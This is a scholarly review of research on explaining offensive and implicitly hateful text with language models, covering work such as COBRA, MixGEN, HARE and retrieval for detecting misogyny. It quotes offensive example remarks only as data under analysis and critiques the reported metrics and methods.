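Ordinary test examples rarely require a model to use the context, because many ToxiGen statements are offensive whoever says them. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a harder test from *counterfactual contexts*, pairs of contexts in which the same words are offensive in one and harmless in the other. They collected 1,000 remarks from a website where people report microaggressions. GPT-3.5 wrote an offensive and a harmless context for each, except for 18 remarks where it failed to produce a harmless one. Annotators then rated the remarks in both contexts. The researchers kept the 172 remarks on which all three annotators agreed, which gave 344 pairs of remark and context.

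One of the remarks is "it's not a big deal, just let it go". It consoles a friend who has broken a cup, but it belittles a woman when a male colleague says it in a conversation about sexual harassment. To score a model, the researchers counted its last field as "harmless" if it contained a phrase such as "not offensive", and as "offensive" otherwise. The final column below can be calculated from the other two because half of the cases are harmless.

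| System | Accuracy | Offensive cases flagged | Harmless cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "offensive" | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| CHARM XL without context | 50.0% | 72.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.2% | 99.4% | 11.0% |
| CHARM XL | 66.5% | 98.8% | 34.2% |
| CHARM XXL (11 billion parameters) | 71.4% | 96.5% | 46.3% |

A model without context gives the same answer in both settings, so it gets exactly one of each pair right and its accuracy is always 50%. The other systems catch nearly all the offensive cases but differ in how often they recognise harmless ones. Even CHARM XXL labels more than half of the harmless remarks offensive. GPT-3.5 and CHARM XL both label "That's a good girl" offensive when a parent says it to a daughter.

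CHARM did better than GPT-3.5, which had written its training data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt led it to read too much into remarks. For example, when a professor tells a student "Wow! You're so articulate!!", GPT-3.5 took this to imply that people of colour are not typically articulate, though the context doesn't mention race. CHARM had also been trained on thousands of "not offensive" frames, whereas GPT-3.5 was given only three examples at a time. GPT-3.5's score of 55.2% is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

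A model might also do well on this test just by checking whether the context mentions friends or family. Of the contexts that annotators picked as the less offensive of each pair, 60% were conversations between friends and 11% were within families, compared with 5% and 3% of the more offensive contexts. A program that called a remark harmless whenever the context mentioned friends or family, and offensive otherwise, would be right for about 71% of the milder contexts and 92% of the worse ones, or 82% overall, which is more than CHARM XXL achieves. The comparison is rough, because these percentages come from a different set of ratings than the 344 cases. Still, a high score wouldn't prove that a model understands why "it's not a big deal" hurts in one conversation and helps in another, since it may only have learned that friends are usually kind to each other.

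People can also disagree about whether a changed verdict is a success. COBRA's test rewards a model for judging the same words differently when the speaker or listener changes. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) makes the same kinds of changes to look for bias. In one of its tasks, models respond to identical jokes while the researchers vary the two people's identities and relationship, for example from casual friends to boss and subordinate. GPT-4o then rates each response on a scale from uncritical agreement to active rejection. A model that objects to a joke from a white boss but accepts it from a Black boss may have understood a difference in power, or it may have applied a rule about race. The model's written explanation should help readers tell which, if it reflects how the model reached its verdict.

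### One reaction for a whole group

Many of the contexts describe people only as "a white person" or "a Black woman", with no role or history. Zhou and colleagues warn that this risks *essentialism*, the assumption that all members of a group share the same qualities and experiences. The reaction fields increase the risk because they predict how a group will feel, so an explanation written to expose one stereotype can introduce another. Some women would be angry about the hiring sentence, some would shrug, and some would agree with the manager. "Women could feel angry" allows for these differences, but the entry for a Black colleague, "annoyance, anger", doesn't.

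Raters could confirm only that a reaction seemed likely to them. All 109 lived in the United States or Canada and had passed a test of their understanding of the seven fields. Of these, 64 described themselves as liberal and 21 as conservative, and 40 said they belonged to a minority. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the test and their prompts probably favour one reading of a statement over a range of interpretations. They don't report having people from a target group judge the reactions attributed to that group.

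A model can misjudge reactions in a consistent direction. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026) cites audits in which language models missed some microaggressions against disabled people, wrongly identified others, and downplayed their emotional impact. If GPT-3.5 understates a reaction and CHARM learns to do the same, their texts match and CHARM's BLEU score rises.

Zhou and colleagues state that they work from a US-centred perspective, and the corpus is entirely in English. "Racial power differential" is a sensible entry for a white and a Black American at work. In another country, the relevant difference might be caste, religion or regional accent, and COBRACORPUS would give a model few examples of these to learn from.

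One remedy is to write separate explanations for separate audiences. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) defines the thing to judge as

$$e_a = (x, C, a)$$

where $x$ is the message, $C$ the context and $a$ the audience, which can be one reader, a subgroup or a community. Its context has five parts: the surrounding text, the circumstances, what the participants know and expect, cultural norms, and the relationship between the people involved. COBRA covers the circumstances and some of the relationship. A moderator could already run CHARM several times with different listeners, but the listener's identity is only a few words long, so the model would still know little about any of them.

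### Counterspeech with the context left out

Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used COBRACORPUS in developing CoARL, a system that writes replies to hateful posts, which they presented in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*. CoARL learns to explain a statement before it learns to answer one. The "intent" in the title is the intent of the reply, which can be informative, positive, questioning or denouncing.

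Training has three phases. In the first, a FLAN-T5 model learns COBRA's seven fields as seven separate tasks, each with its own instruction, such as to explain the implied meaning of an offensive statement. In the second, it learns from 13,952 replies to 3,488 hateful statements. The researchers freeze the model's existing weights at this stage and train only a small addition, so that it doesn't forget what it learned about explanations. For a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times d$, the addition is

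$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times d$, and $r$ is small. If $d$ is 1,000 and $r$ is 16, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million.

In the last phase, the model writes replies and three classifiers score them. $PC$ runs from -1 for a reply that opposes the hateful statement to 1 for one that supports it. $AQ$ is the quality of the argument and $T$ is toxicity, both from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to increase the average

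$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1-PC}{2} + AQ + (1-T)\right)$$

A reply with $PC = -0.6$, $AQ = 0.8$ and $T = 0.1$ gets $(0.8+0.8+0.9)/3 = 0.83$.

CoARL's seven instructions contain the statement but not its speaker, listener or situation, so they leave out the context that COBRA was designed to add. As with CHARM without context, the model is trained on the same statement several times with different target explanations. The instructions also label every statement offensive, including those that GPT-3.5 had judged harmless in their setting. This may do little damage for blatantly hateful posts, but a system trained this way could write a rebuttal to a harmless remark, such as a teacher's compliment.

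Learning to explain seems to help a little. When Hengle and colleagues left out the explanation phase, argument quality fell from 0.824 to 0.816 and ROUGE-L from 0.221 to 0.216, while toxicity rose from 0.067 to 0.124. A FLAN-T5 model trained only with the explanation phase also wrote less toxic replies than the original model (0.263 against 0.321). Thirty-five human judges preferred CoARL's replies to GPT-3.5's in 62% of comparisons for argument strength and 59% for relevance. They also compared CoARL with a version that lacked reinforcement learning. That version had been through the explanation phase too, so neither comparison shows whether COBRA's explanations made the replies better.

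### Toxic reasoning: describing the message instead of its effects

The fixed options in *ToxiREX* come from a schema that challenges COBRA's approach to intent and reactions. In *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) argue that definitions of toxic language should rest on what a message conveys, not on the author's intent or its effect on readers. They doubt that language models reliably infer intent, which requires a model of the author's mind, or predict effects, which requires a model of the reader. Even a correct prediction would not show which pattern in the text led the model to it.

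They also argue that intent and effect give readers more to disagree about. A message affects people only through its wording or its meaning, so readers must decide what it means before judging its effect. Two people may agree that the compliment implies something about non-white speakers and still disagree about whether the colleague will avoid the speaker afterwards.

This argument concerns how to define toxic language, and COBRA doesn't define offensiveness by the listener's reaction. But CHARM generates its offensiveness judgment after the predicted reactions, so a doubtful prediction about someone's feelings can influence whether it labels the remark offensive. However, moderators need some idea of posts' effects if they want to deal with the most harmful ones first. Schouten and colleagues themselves accept that some categories depend on motive. For example, a condescending explanation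 to a woman may contain nothing insulting but still be sexist because of why the speaker thought she needed it.

Their schema splits an implication into a proposition and people's attitudes to it. The proposition says that someone is in a situation, has a quality or behaves in some way. It can be positive or negative, can compare two groups, and can concern the past, present or future. The attitudes are what the author appears to believe, want or intend, what an ordinary person would believe or want, and what an expert would believe. For the hiring sentence, the proposition could be that women are less qualified than men, which is a negative quality and a comparison between two groups. The author appears to believe this, but an expert wouldn't.

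These attitudes are interpretations of the message in its context, not claims about what the author thinks. A statement such as "The author appears to believe that women are less qualified" is therefore easier to defend than COBRA's account of the speaker's intent. Schouten and colleagues left the target group's reaction out of the schema because they knew of no category of toxic language that depends on it.

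Unlike COBRA, which has invented speakers and listeners but no earlier conversation, *ToxiREX* uses real Reddit threads as context, most of them around five comments long, in six languages. The earlier comments can be essential to understanding a reply. In an example from the position paper, one user writes that a woman needs hitting in the face with a chair, and another replies, "A brick is more effective." The reply is harmless on its own, even if the setting is described as an online discussion between two strangers. But threads rarely reveal who the users are, so they help less with a remark like the compliment, whose meaning depends on who is speaking.

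The schema requires less guessing about what people think, but still some. Schouten and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of the attitudes with the annotators', using comments where the model and an annotator had described the implication similarly. The model's rating of what the comment's author believes matched the annotators' exactly in 9 of 20 cases, and its rating of how much the author wants the implication to be true matched exactly in none of 9.

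## Explaining statements that need background knowledge: MixGEN and implicit misogyny

Some remarks make sense only to people who know a fact that isn't in the text or in a description of the setting. *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Italian Facebook comment about a woman: "Pozzi was better, she didn't sing but ... the job was the same." Moana Pozzi was a famous porn actress, so the comment implies that the other woman is promiscuous. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, evidently didn't recognise the name and wrote that Pozzi was the better singer. Researchers have tried to supply such knowledge from databases, from other language models and from books.

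### Three kinds of knowledge in MixGEN

Sridhar and Yang (2022), in *Explaining Toxic Text via Knowledge Enhanced Text Generation*, built MixGEN to write less generic implied statements for posts from the Social Bias Frames corpus (SBIC). They started from BART, whose encoder turns the post into one vector per token and whose decoder generates the explanation from those vectors. They added each kind of knowledge to BART in a different way.

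*Expert knowledge* comes from the SBIC annotators' judgements, such as whether a post targets a group. (The name is generous, since most of the annotators were crowd workers.) Sridhar and Yang trained BERT classifiers to predict these judgements. Such a classifier has several attention heads, each of which gives every token a weight. The researchers used these weights to change BART's vectors:

$$h'_j = h_j + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_{ij} v_i$$

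Here $h_j$ is the encoder's vector for token $j$, $m$ is the number of heads, $a_{ij}$ is the weight that head $i$ gives the token, and $v_i$ is a learned vector. Tokens that the classifier weights heavily, perhaps "women" in the hiring sentence, change the most. New posts need no annotation, because the classifier supplies the weights.

*Explicit knowledge* comes from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts stored as two concepts joined by a relation, such as "car", "is a", "vehicle". A program looks up the post's nouns, verbs and adjectives, and ranks the facts it finds by how rare the word is and how strong the relation is. It then writes the top 20 as short sentences and appends them to the post.

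*Implicit knowledge* is what an older language model has learned from its training text. One BART model predicts the target group, and GPT-2 completes prompts about that group, such as "were known for" or "worked as". Another BART model is trained to generate these completions from the post, and then to write the implied statement. The prejudice in GPT-2's output is usually a defect, but it is useful here because the system needs information about what people believe about a group, not what is true of it.

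To combine the three, Sridhar and Yang took two models of each kind, joined their six implied statements into one string, and trained a final BART model to write a single statement from it. The final model's input doesn't include the post, so it can only choose among the six statements or merge them. In one joke, a black man can't say "thanks officer!" or "hey dad!". Models of the three kinds wrote that black people are criminals, don't have fathers and can't be trusted. The final model wrote "black men abandon their kids", which is close to one of the annotators' statements.

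### Scores that depend on the baseline

MixGEN scored highest on both collections that Sridhar and Yang used:

| Model | SBIC, BLEU | SBIC, ROUGE-L | Latent Hatred, BLEU | Latent Hatred, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 50.5 | 47.6 | 46.0 | 32.3 |
| With expert knowledge | 63.7 | 60.8 | 40.4 | 23.4 |
| With explicit knowledge | 64.5 | 61.7 | 46.3 | 32.7 |
| With implicit knowledge | 68.9 | 66.2 | 46.3 | 33.1 |
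| MixGEN | 69.6 | 66.9 | 46.7 | 34.0 |

They sorted each model's outputs for 200 SBIC posts by hand rather than collecting ratings from readers, partly to spare people the harmful content. They judged 137 of MixGEN's outputs accurate, compared with 99 of GPT-2's and 130 from the model with implicit knowledge alone. More than half of MixGEN's lead over GPT-2 comes from harmless posts. GPT-2 invented a stereotype for 46 posts where the annotators had written none, and MixGEN did so for 24. The number of statements that named the right group but the wrong stereotype fell only from 37 with GPT-2 to 27 with MixGEN.

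Every tweet in *Latent Hatred* has an implied statement, so a model can't raise its score by leaving the explanation blank. On this dataset, MixGEN beat plain BART by less than one BLEU point. Sridhar and Yang attribute the small gain to the single reference per tweet.

Yadav and colleagues later reran the parts of MixGEN that they could reproduce and found almost the opposite pattern. On SBIC, plain BART scored 72.2 BLEU, about the same as BART with implicit knowledge (72.1) and higher than BART with explicit knowledge (68.4). Only BERTScore was still higher with the added knowledge. On *Latent Hatred*, however, explicit knowledge raised BLEU from 38.4 to 47.2. The two papers' scores for explicit knowledge differ by at most 4 points, but their scores for plain BART on SBIC differ by more than 20. Much of MixGEN's original advantage on SBIC may therefore be due to a poorly trained baseline.

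Yadav and colleagues then replaced the 20 highest-ranked ConceptNet facts with the 20 lowest-ranked ones, or with 20 chosen at random. If the facts' content helped, scores should have fallen. Instead, random facts gave the best BLEU on both collections, 69.7 on SBIC and 48.3 on *Latent Hatred*. So the gain on *Latent Hatred* can't come from the content of the highest-ranked facts. Results were similar with StereoKG, a small database of stereotypes from Twitter and Reddit, except on SBIC, where the highest-ranked entries beat random ones by about 3 points.

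Background knowledge may still be useful, because the highest-ranked facts tested here were hardly relevant. Two annotators rated how well the facts could explain the implied stereotypes in 20 tweets from *Latent Hatred*. On a five-point scale that apparently starts at 0, ConceptNet's facts averaged 0.3 and 0.2. ConceptNet contains general facts, such as that a car is a vehicle, which do little to explain why a joke insults someone.

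Background written for the whole post may be more useful than facts about single words. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for neutral background on each *Latent Hatred* tweet, without telling it that the task was about hate speech. They gave this background to a classifier that labels tweets but doesn't explain them. Its F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.75, compared with 0.74 using ConceptNet and 0.70 using Wikipedia descriptions of the names in the tweet. With the same generated background, F1 ranged from 0.71 to 0.75 depending on how the researchers fed it to the classifier, so the method of adding knowledge mattered about as much as its source.

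### Asking for the missing premise

A language model may also know the relevant stereotype but fail to apply it. To elicit this knowledge, Muti and colleagues based their 2024 prompts on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a *warrant* is the general assumption, often unstated, that supports a claim. One worked example in their prompt is the hiring sentence, with the claim "hiring more women would lower our standards" and the warrant "women are less qualified than men". The language model then has to identify the claim and the warrant of a new text, step by step, before judging whether the text is misogynous. With a simpler prompt, it has to identify only the text's implied assumptions before giving a verdict.

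The researchers tested two small models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. The Italian data, ImplicIT-Mis, consist of 1,120 Facebook comments on news about women and on pages known to tolerate misogyny. The English data, SBIC+, consist of 2,409 posts about women, nearly all from SBIC. Every text in both collections is misogynous, so the researchers could measure detection only by recall, the share of texts that a model flags, and a model that flagged every text would score a perfect 1.

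Llama's recall was highest when it was given worked examples and asked only for a verdict, at 0.738 in Italian and 0.719 in English. Asking for the warrant lowered recall slightly in Italian, to 0.725, and considerably in English, to 0.594. With the simpler prompt for implied assumptions, recall was 0.480 in Italian and 0.616 in English. Some of the English loss comes from Llama's safety training, because the researchers counted a refusal to answer as "not misogynous". Counting refusals as correct would have raised the 0.616 to 0.913.

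In other cases, Llama's errors came from the reasoning itself. One Italian comment calls a woman a happy "anoressica bugiarda" (anorexic liar). Llama classified the comment as not misogynous on the grounds that anorexia affects both men and women, although the feminine ending of "anoressica" shows that the target is a woman.

### Seven kinds of failure

Muti and colleagues read 150 outputs in each language and sorted the errors into seven types. The Italian outputs came from Llama with the warrant prompt and the English ones from Mistral with the implied-assumption prompt, so the columns differ in model and prompt as well as language.

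| Failure | Italian | English | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm or irony | 2 | 26 | A man jokes that his pet name for his wife is "sandwich making machine"; the model finds no generalisation about women |
| Figurative language | 14 | 1 | A comment says people will fight over a stuffed animal placed between them; the model writes "Men argue easily" |
| Wrong translation | 10 | – | "La lagna di mezzanotte" (roughly "the midnight whine"); the model writes about witches |
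| Opposite intention | 12 | 9 | "Good girls don't get raped"; the model writes that women control whether they get raped |
| Denial of misogyny | 3 | 4 | The model describes the misogyny correctly, then answers that there is none |
| Missing reference | 17 | 0 | The comment about Pozzi |
| Wrong inference | 42 | 34 | Errors that fit no other type |

Of the 150 Italian outputs, 100 contained an error, as did 74 of the English ones. Missing references and figurative language account for nearly a third of the Italian errors, whereas irony is the most common specific type in English because SBIC contains many jokes. The largest type in both languages is a catch-all, which limits what we can learn about causes from the list.

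The example of "opposite intention" is less clear than the label suggests. The model's output, that women control whether they get raped, is a fair account of what the comment implies. It is objectionable only if it is a claim about women rather than a description of the comment, and readers can't tell which it is without the words "this implies that".

The automatic scores reflected little of these problems. Mistral's English outputs had a BERTScore of 0.823 against the human references, and Muti and colleagues took values in this range to mean that the models' explanations matched people's. Yet about half of the outputs they read were wrong. BLEU and BERTScore also ranked the models differently. Llama's English warrants scored 0.871 on BLEU and Mistral's assumptions only 0.361, but Mistral was slightly ahead on BERTScore.

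### Categories compared with sentences

A year later, Muti, Emmery and colleagues (2025), in *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights*, tested whether models could at least name the kind of misogyny in a text. They took 13 "social dynamics" from feminist research, including victim blaming, double standards and sexual objectification, and experts labelled 500 English and 400 Italian texts. Of the nine small models tested, GPT-4o-mini did best when given no worked examples, with an average F1 across the categories of 0.134 in English and 0.216 in Italian. Always choosing the two most common categories would score 0.078 in English and 0.063 in Italian.

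Many errors came from models matching words in the text to similar words in the label. Models labelled an Italian comment meaning "you can't blame them for being stupid" as victim blaming, probably because the Italian words for "blame" and "blaming" share a root. They labelled an English post about "the next girl to reject me" as rejection of feminism.

GPT-4o-mini's free-text explanations were right more often than its categories. The researchers asked it for both and checked 100 texts per language. In English, the explanation was right for 76 texts and at least one category was right for 64. In Italian, the counts were 62 and 61. But the explanations were often vague. For the comment "Like Elodie she stood on the freeway", the model chose a suitable category, derogatory treatment, and wrote that the text criticises Elodie's behaviour. Elodie is an Italian singer, and standing by the freeway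 is a euphemism for street prostitution. The explanation mentioned neither fact, so it wouldn't help a moderator who didn't already understand the comment.

### Retrieval step by step

In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing facts through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches relevant passages and gives them to the model before it writes. They compared three sources: Wikipedia; the slang section of Wiktionary, with about 530 Italian entries and 22,000 English ones; and two books, Kate Manne's *Down Girl*, a philosophical account of misogyny, and *Gender Hate Online*, a collection of studies of anti-feminism on the internet.

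One Italian comment declares silence dignified, accuses someone of "killing the other murdered women again", and ends, "But the show must go on, right?" It names nobody. It appeared under a post proposing Elena Cecchettin as woman of the year. Her sister Giulia, a student, had been murdered by her ex-boyfriend in November 2023, and Elena had then published a letter blaming patriarchy and rape culture. With Wikipedia as the source, the system works as follows:

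1. **Entity extraction.** A program picks out names from the comment and the post above it, and joins partial names into full ones. Only the post contains "Elena Cecchettin", so without it there would be nothing to look up.
2. **Retrieval.** The program searches a local index of Wikipedia pages about people, feminism and violence against women, as well as the live site. It finds the article on Giulia Cecchettin's murder.
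3. **First compression.** Each sentence of an article gets 3 points for containing one of the names, 2 for a keyword such as "femicide" or "rape", and 1 for being among the first three sentences. A sentence about Elena's letter could get 5 points even if it came late in the article. The program keeps at most eight sentences and 1,500 characters.
4. **Reranking.** The program turns the candidate pages, the name and the comment with its post into vectors. It then ranks the pages by their similarity to both the name and the comment, and keeps up to three per name.
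5. **Second compression.** It drops every sentence whose cosine similarity to the comment and post is 0.3 or lower. This step changed recall only from 0.881 to 0.883.
6. **Generation.** Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, receives the comment, the post and the remaining sentences. It writes the implied assumption and then answers yes or no.

Without retrieval, Llama wrote "Women are exploited to attract audiences and attention." With the Wikipedia passage, it wrote "Women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified." The second version identifies whom the comment attacks and for what.

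The other sources need fewer steps. For slang, the program looks up the words of the text and keeps definitions marked vulgar, derogatory or offensive. For the books, it compares the text with two-sentence passages and takes the two most similar if their similarity exceeds 0.6. Book retrieval therefore doesn't depend on names, but the passages are about misogyny in general, not the people in the comment.

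### Lower recall, better-liked explanations

Context helped detection in Italian even without retrieval. Adding the headline or post above each comment raised recall from 0.771 to 0.891 with English instructions, and from 0.838 to 0.865 with Italian ones. Retrieval from the books raised recall to 0.923 and retrieval from slang raised it to 0.916, both smaller improvements than the headline or post had given. Retrieval from Wikipedia didn't help, although it returned something for 87% of the comments.

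In English, where the posts came without context, retrieval lowered recall from 0.966 to 0.806 with slang and 0.723 with the books. Wikipedia left recall almost unchanged at 0.962, as expected, since it returned something for only 3.4% of the posts.

The fall in recall to 0.723 is too large to attribute to the book passages alone without further evidence. The books yielded a passage for only 40.8% of the English posts. If recall stayed at 0.966 for the posts without a passage, it must have dropped to about 0.37 for those with one. More likely, the instructions also had an effect. The prompt for the books has different worked examples from the baseline prompt and divides the task into numbered steps.

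The same doubt applies to the gain from slang in Italian, where the program found a slang entry for under 10% of the comments. The baseline missed 10.9% of all comments. If it missed the same share of the comments with a slang entry, perfect retrieval could have added only about 1 point of recall, but the reported gain is 2.5 points.

Two raters scored explanations for 100 texts in each language. Crescenzi and colleagues use *faithfulness* for how well the text and any retrieved evidence support an explanation, not whether it reflects how the model reached its verdict. An explanation gets 2 if it identifies the misogynistic assumption and has clear support, 1 if it is vague or incomplete, and 0 if it is unsupported or invented. The raters also chose the explanation they preferred, with ties allowed. The table gives each source's preference rate as a share of the judgements for which it provided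 an explanation.

| Source | Faithfulness, Italian | Faithfulness, English | Preferred, Italian | Preferred, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.590 | 1.345 | 0.215 | 0.460 |
| Wikipedia | 0.659 | 1.083 | 0.237 | 0.361 |
| Slang | 0.765 | 1.304 | 0.255 | 0.500 |
| Feminist books | 0.925 | 1.360 | 0.408 | 0.538 |

In English, the books gave the lowest recall but the explanations that raters liked best. This is possible because the raters already knew that every text was misogynous and judged only the explanation. A model can describe the insult well and still answer "no", which is one reason to test separately whether its explanation and verdict agree.

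However, the English preference for the books is weak evidence. Even if all the judgements were independent, the 8-point gap between 0.538 and 0.460 would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The Italian gap of 19 points is much harder to attribute to chance, as is the rise in faithfulness from 0.590 to 0.925. But 0.925 is still below the score for a vague or incomplete explanation, and raters chose none of the explanations in 61 of the 200 Italian judgements.

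Crescenzi and colleagues also pooled the three sources. Among judgements with a clear winner, retrieval beat the baseline 88 to 18 in Italian and 86 to 27 in English. This comparison favours retrieval because each text could have up to three explanations from retrieval but only one from the baseline. If raters had picked at random, retrieval would have won about 70% of the time in Italian and 67% in English. It won 83% and 76%, so some advantage remains.

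### Who judged, and which texts

Both raters co-wrote the paper. They weren't told which system had written each explanation, but they had to see the evidence to judge whether it supported the explanation, and the evidence probably revealed the system in some cases. In the first round, Cohen's kappa for preference was 0.286 in Italian and 0.333 in English, and for faithfulness it was about 0.5 in both languages. The raters then discussed their disagreements and rated those cases again, which raised agreement to 0.925 in Italian and 0.702 in English. Because the higher figures came after discussion, they don't measure how well independent raters would agree.

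The sample also favoured texts for which the program had retrieved more evidence. It had found book passages for 87 of the 100 Italian texts and 93 of the English ones, compared with 29.6% and 40.8% of the full collections. The ratings therefore measure how good the explanations are when retrieval finds something.

Neither collection contains a harmless text, which is a more serious gap for moderation, and none of the worked examples in the prompts has the answer "no". A passage from a book on misogyny could easily lead a model to label an innocent comment as misogynistic, and the experiment cannot detect this. High recall may partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes".

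Crescenzi and colleagues also checked whether retrieval fixed the seven known kinds of failure. They counted 21 solved problems in Italian and 9 in English, but they looked only at texts where retrieval had already done well, so these counts can't show how often retrieval fixes a given problem. In Italian, the most common solved problems were wrong inferences, with 9 cases, followed by opposite intention, with 6. The Italian count includes no missing references, although the paper presents the Cecchettin comment as an example of one.

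Retrieval can also add the wrong knowledge. One English post mocks a "roastie" for thinking that women can be "fa", or forever alone. "Roastie" is a derogatory word for women used by incels, men who blame women for their own lack of sexual partners. Retrieval supplied the slang dictionary's definition of "roastie", and the model wrote about promiscuity. Its explanation left out the incel belief behind the mockery, that any woman can find a partner whenever she likes.

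All the main results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, which is small and dated by the standards of late 2026. In one Italian test with a 1-billion-parameter model, Wikipedia raised recall from 0.754 to 0.949, a far larger gain than the 8-billion model got from any source. A current large model may already be able to identify Elena Cecchettin, so looking her up would help less. Retrieval would still be needed for people who became known after the model was trained.

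## HARE and SMARTER: training on explanations written by language models

People wrote nearly all the explanations used to train the early systems, which was slow and unpleasant work. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write one in seconds. Researchers soon began using such text to train models that explain statements and detectors that mainly label posts. COBRACORPUS, which GPT-3.5 generated, is an example of training data for the first kind. This approach is a form of *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher".

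### ChatGPT compared with human annotators

Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, took 795 tweets from *Latent Hatred*, all labelled as implicit hate. They asked ChatGPT whether each tweet was implicitly hateful and why, in one sentence. They asked three times, each in a new chat, and averaged the answers. The result was 636 tweets classed as hateful (80%), 146 as not hateful and 13 as undecided. The sample contained no harmless tweets, so the test couldn't reveal false alarms.

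One tweet asks whether "identitarianism" has a better future than the alt-right label, and mentions the white supremacist group Identity Evropa. For this tweet, the annotator wrote "non-white people are enemies". ChatGPT called the tweet unclear in one answer, hateful in another because it promoted a white-centric future, and harmless in a third because it only asked for opinions.

Crowd workers then rated explanations of 100 tweets from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity, the same two criteria the team had used for Chain of Explanation. ChatGPT's explanations averaged 5.39 for clarity and the annotators' averaged 4.68, a statistically significant difference, but the two sets did not differ significantly in informativeness.

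The clarity result is not very surprising, because the annotators had to follow a fixed pattern and a full sentence is easier to understand than "non-white people are enemies". The informativeness result may understate ChatGPT's ability. The researchers picked one of its three answers at random, so some of the explanations may have argued that the tweet was harmless, even though raters were judging how well each explanation showed why readers would find the tweet hateful.

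Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT explains implicit hate about as well as the annotators did. They warn that it can convince lay readers even when its verdict is wrong, so anyone using it to help label data should be especially careful.

### HARE: writing out the missing steps

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) argue in *HARE* that human annotations are poor training material because they skip the reasoning. For the joke "How dark is my humour? It picks cotton", the Social Bias Frames corpus (SBIC) gives the implied statement "black folks are slaves". To connect the two, a reader has to know that "dark" can also refer to skin and that enslaved Black Americans picked cotton. Crowd workers wrote such steps for SLIGHT, while Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write them, for about $40 per version of their method.

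There are two versions. Fr-HARE ("free") shows GPT-3.5 only the post and asks it to explain step by step whether the post is offensive. Co-HARE ("conditioned") also supplies the annotators' target group and implied statement, and asks how the post leads to them. The training data then take shape as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 writes four explanations for each SBIC post, or eight for each *Latent Hatred* tweet.
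2. GPT-3.5 reads the post again together with each explanation and chooses a label.
3. If this label matches the annotators', the student learns to write the label followed by the explanation. If it doesn't, the student learns only the correct label.

Like the Social Bias Frames models, the student writes its label before its explanation, so any improvement in detection must come from how training on explanations changes its weights.

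The table shows F1 for a FLAN-T5 student with 780 million parameters. For the last two columns, the student trained only on SBIC. DynaHate is a collection of posts that people wrote to fool a classifier.

| What the student learns to write | SBIC | Latent Hatred | HateXplain | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 82.8 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| Label, target group, implied statement | 83.7 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 67.4 |
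| Fr-HARE | 86.2 | 74.6 | 78.9 | 75.2 |
| Co-HARE | 85.6 | 76.7 | 78.5 | 75.0 |

The annotators' own statements hardly helped. GPT-3.5's explanations added between 1.5 and 3.6 points on the collections used for training and up to 8 on the new ones. The students also outscored their teacher, which reached 81.8 on SBIC and 65.7 on *Latent Hatred* without training, presumably because they also learned from the annotators' labels. Part of the gain may come from additional training steps rather than the content of the explanations. All the students made ten passes through their data, so if each of the four or eight explanations counted as a separate example, the HARE students took several times as many steps.

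The gain on DynaHate also has a cost that F1 hides. If $A$ is the accuracy and $F$ the F1 score, both as fractions, the share of all posts that a model correctly flags is

$$t = \frac{F(1-A)}{2(1-F)}$$

Fr-HARE's accuracy on DynaHate was 68.1%, which gives $t = 0.48$. About 54% of DynaHate is hateful, so if the test posts had the same mix, Fr-HARE caught 89% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 57% of the harmless ones. By the same calculation, the student trained on labels alone caught 68% and wrongly flagged 40%, while Co-HARE caught 83% and wrongly flagged 46%. Much of the improvement, especially for Fr-HARE, therefore comes from flagging more posts, both hateful and harmless.

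Yang and colleagues noticed this oversensitivity in individual outputs. In one joke, a grandfather's last words are shouted, with a swear word, at the child shaking his ladder. The annotators considered it harmless, but Co-HARE labelled it offensive and generated an explanation that the post implies the grandfather is a woman and that women "need to be controlled by men".

### Correct labels with false explanations

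HARE keeps any explanation that leads to the right label, regardless of what else it contains. In another SBIC joke, the answer to why so many white people own pets is "Because they can't own people anymore." The annotators wrote "black people should be slaves". GPT-3.5 wrote that the joke stereotypes white people and makes light of slavery, which is arguably the better reading. The two explanations differ on whom the joke attacks, but HARE would keep both because both lead to the label "offensive".

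The students' explanations contain clear factual errors, even among the outputs that Yang and colleagues list as successes. One post misspells Nietzsche's name, credits him with the idea that races evolve by killing off the weak, and insults Black Americans. Both students correctly labelled it offensive, but Fr-HARE described Nietzsche, who died in 1900, as known for his role in the Holocaust, and Co-HARE called him a prominent figure in the American Revolution. In another post, "reds" evidently means left-wing strikers, but Co-HARE explained it as a derogatory term for black people. These errors don't lower a detector's F1 score, but a moderator who copied such an explanation into a message to the user would be unable to defend it.

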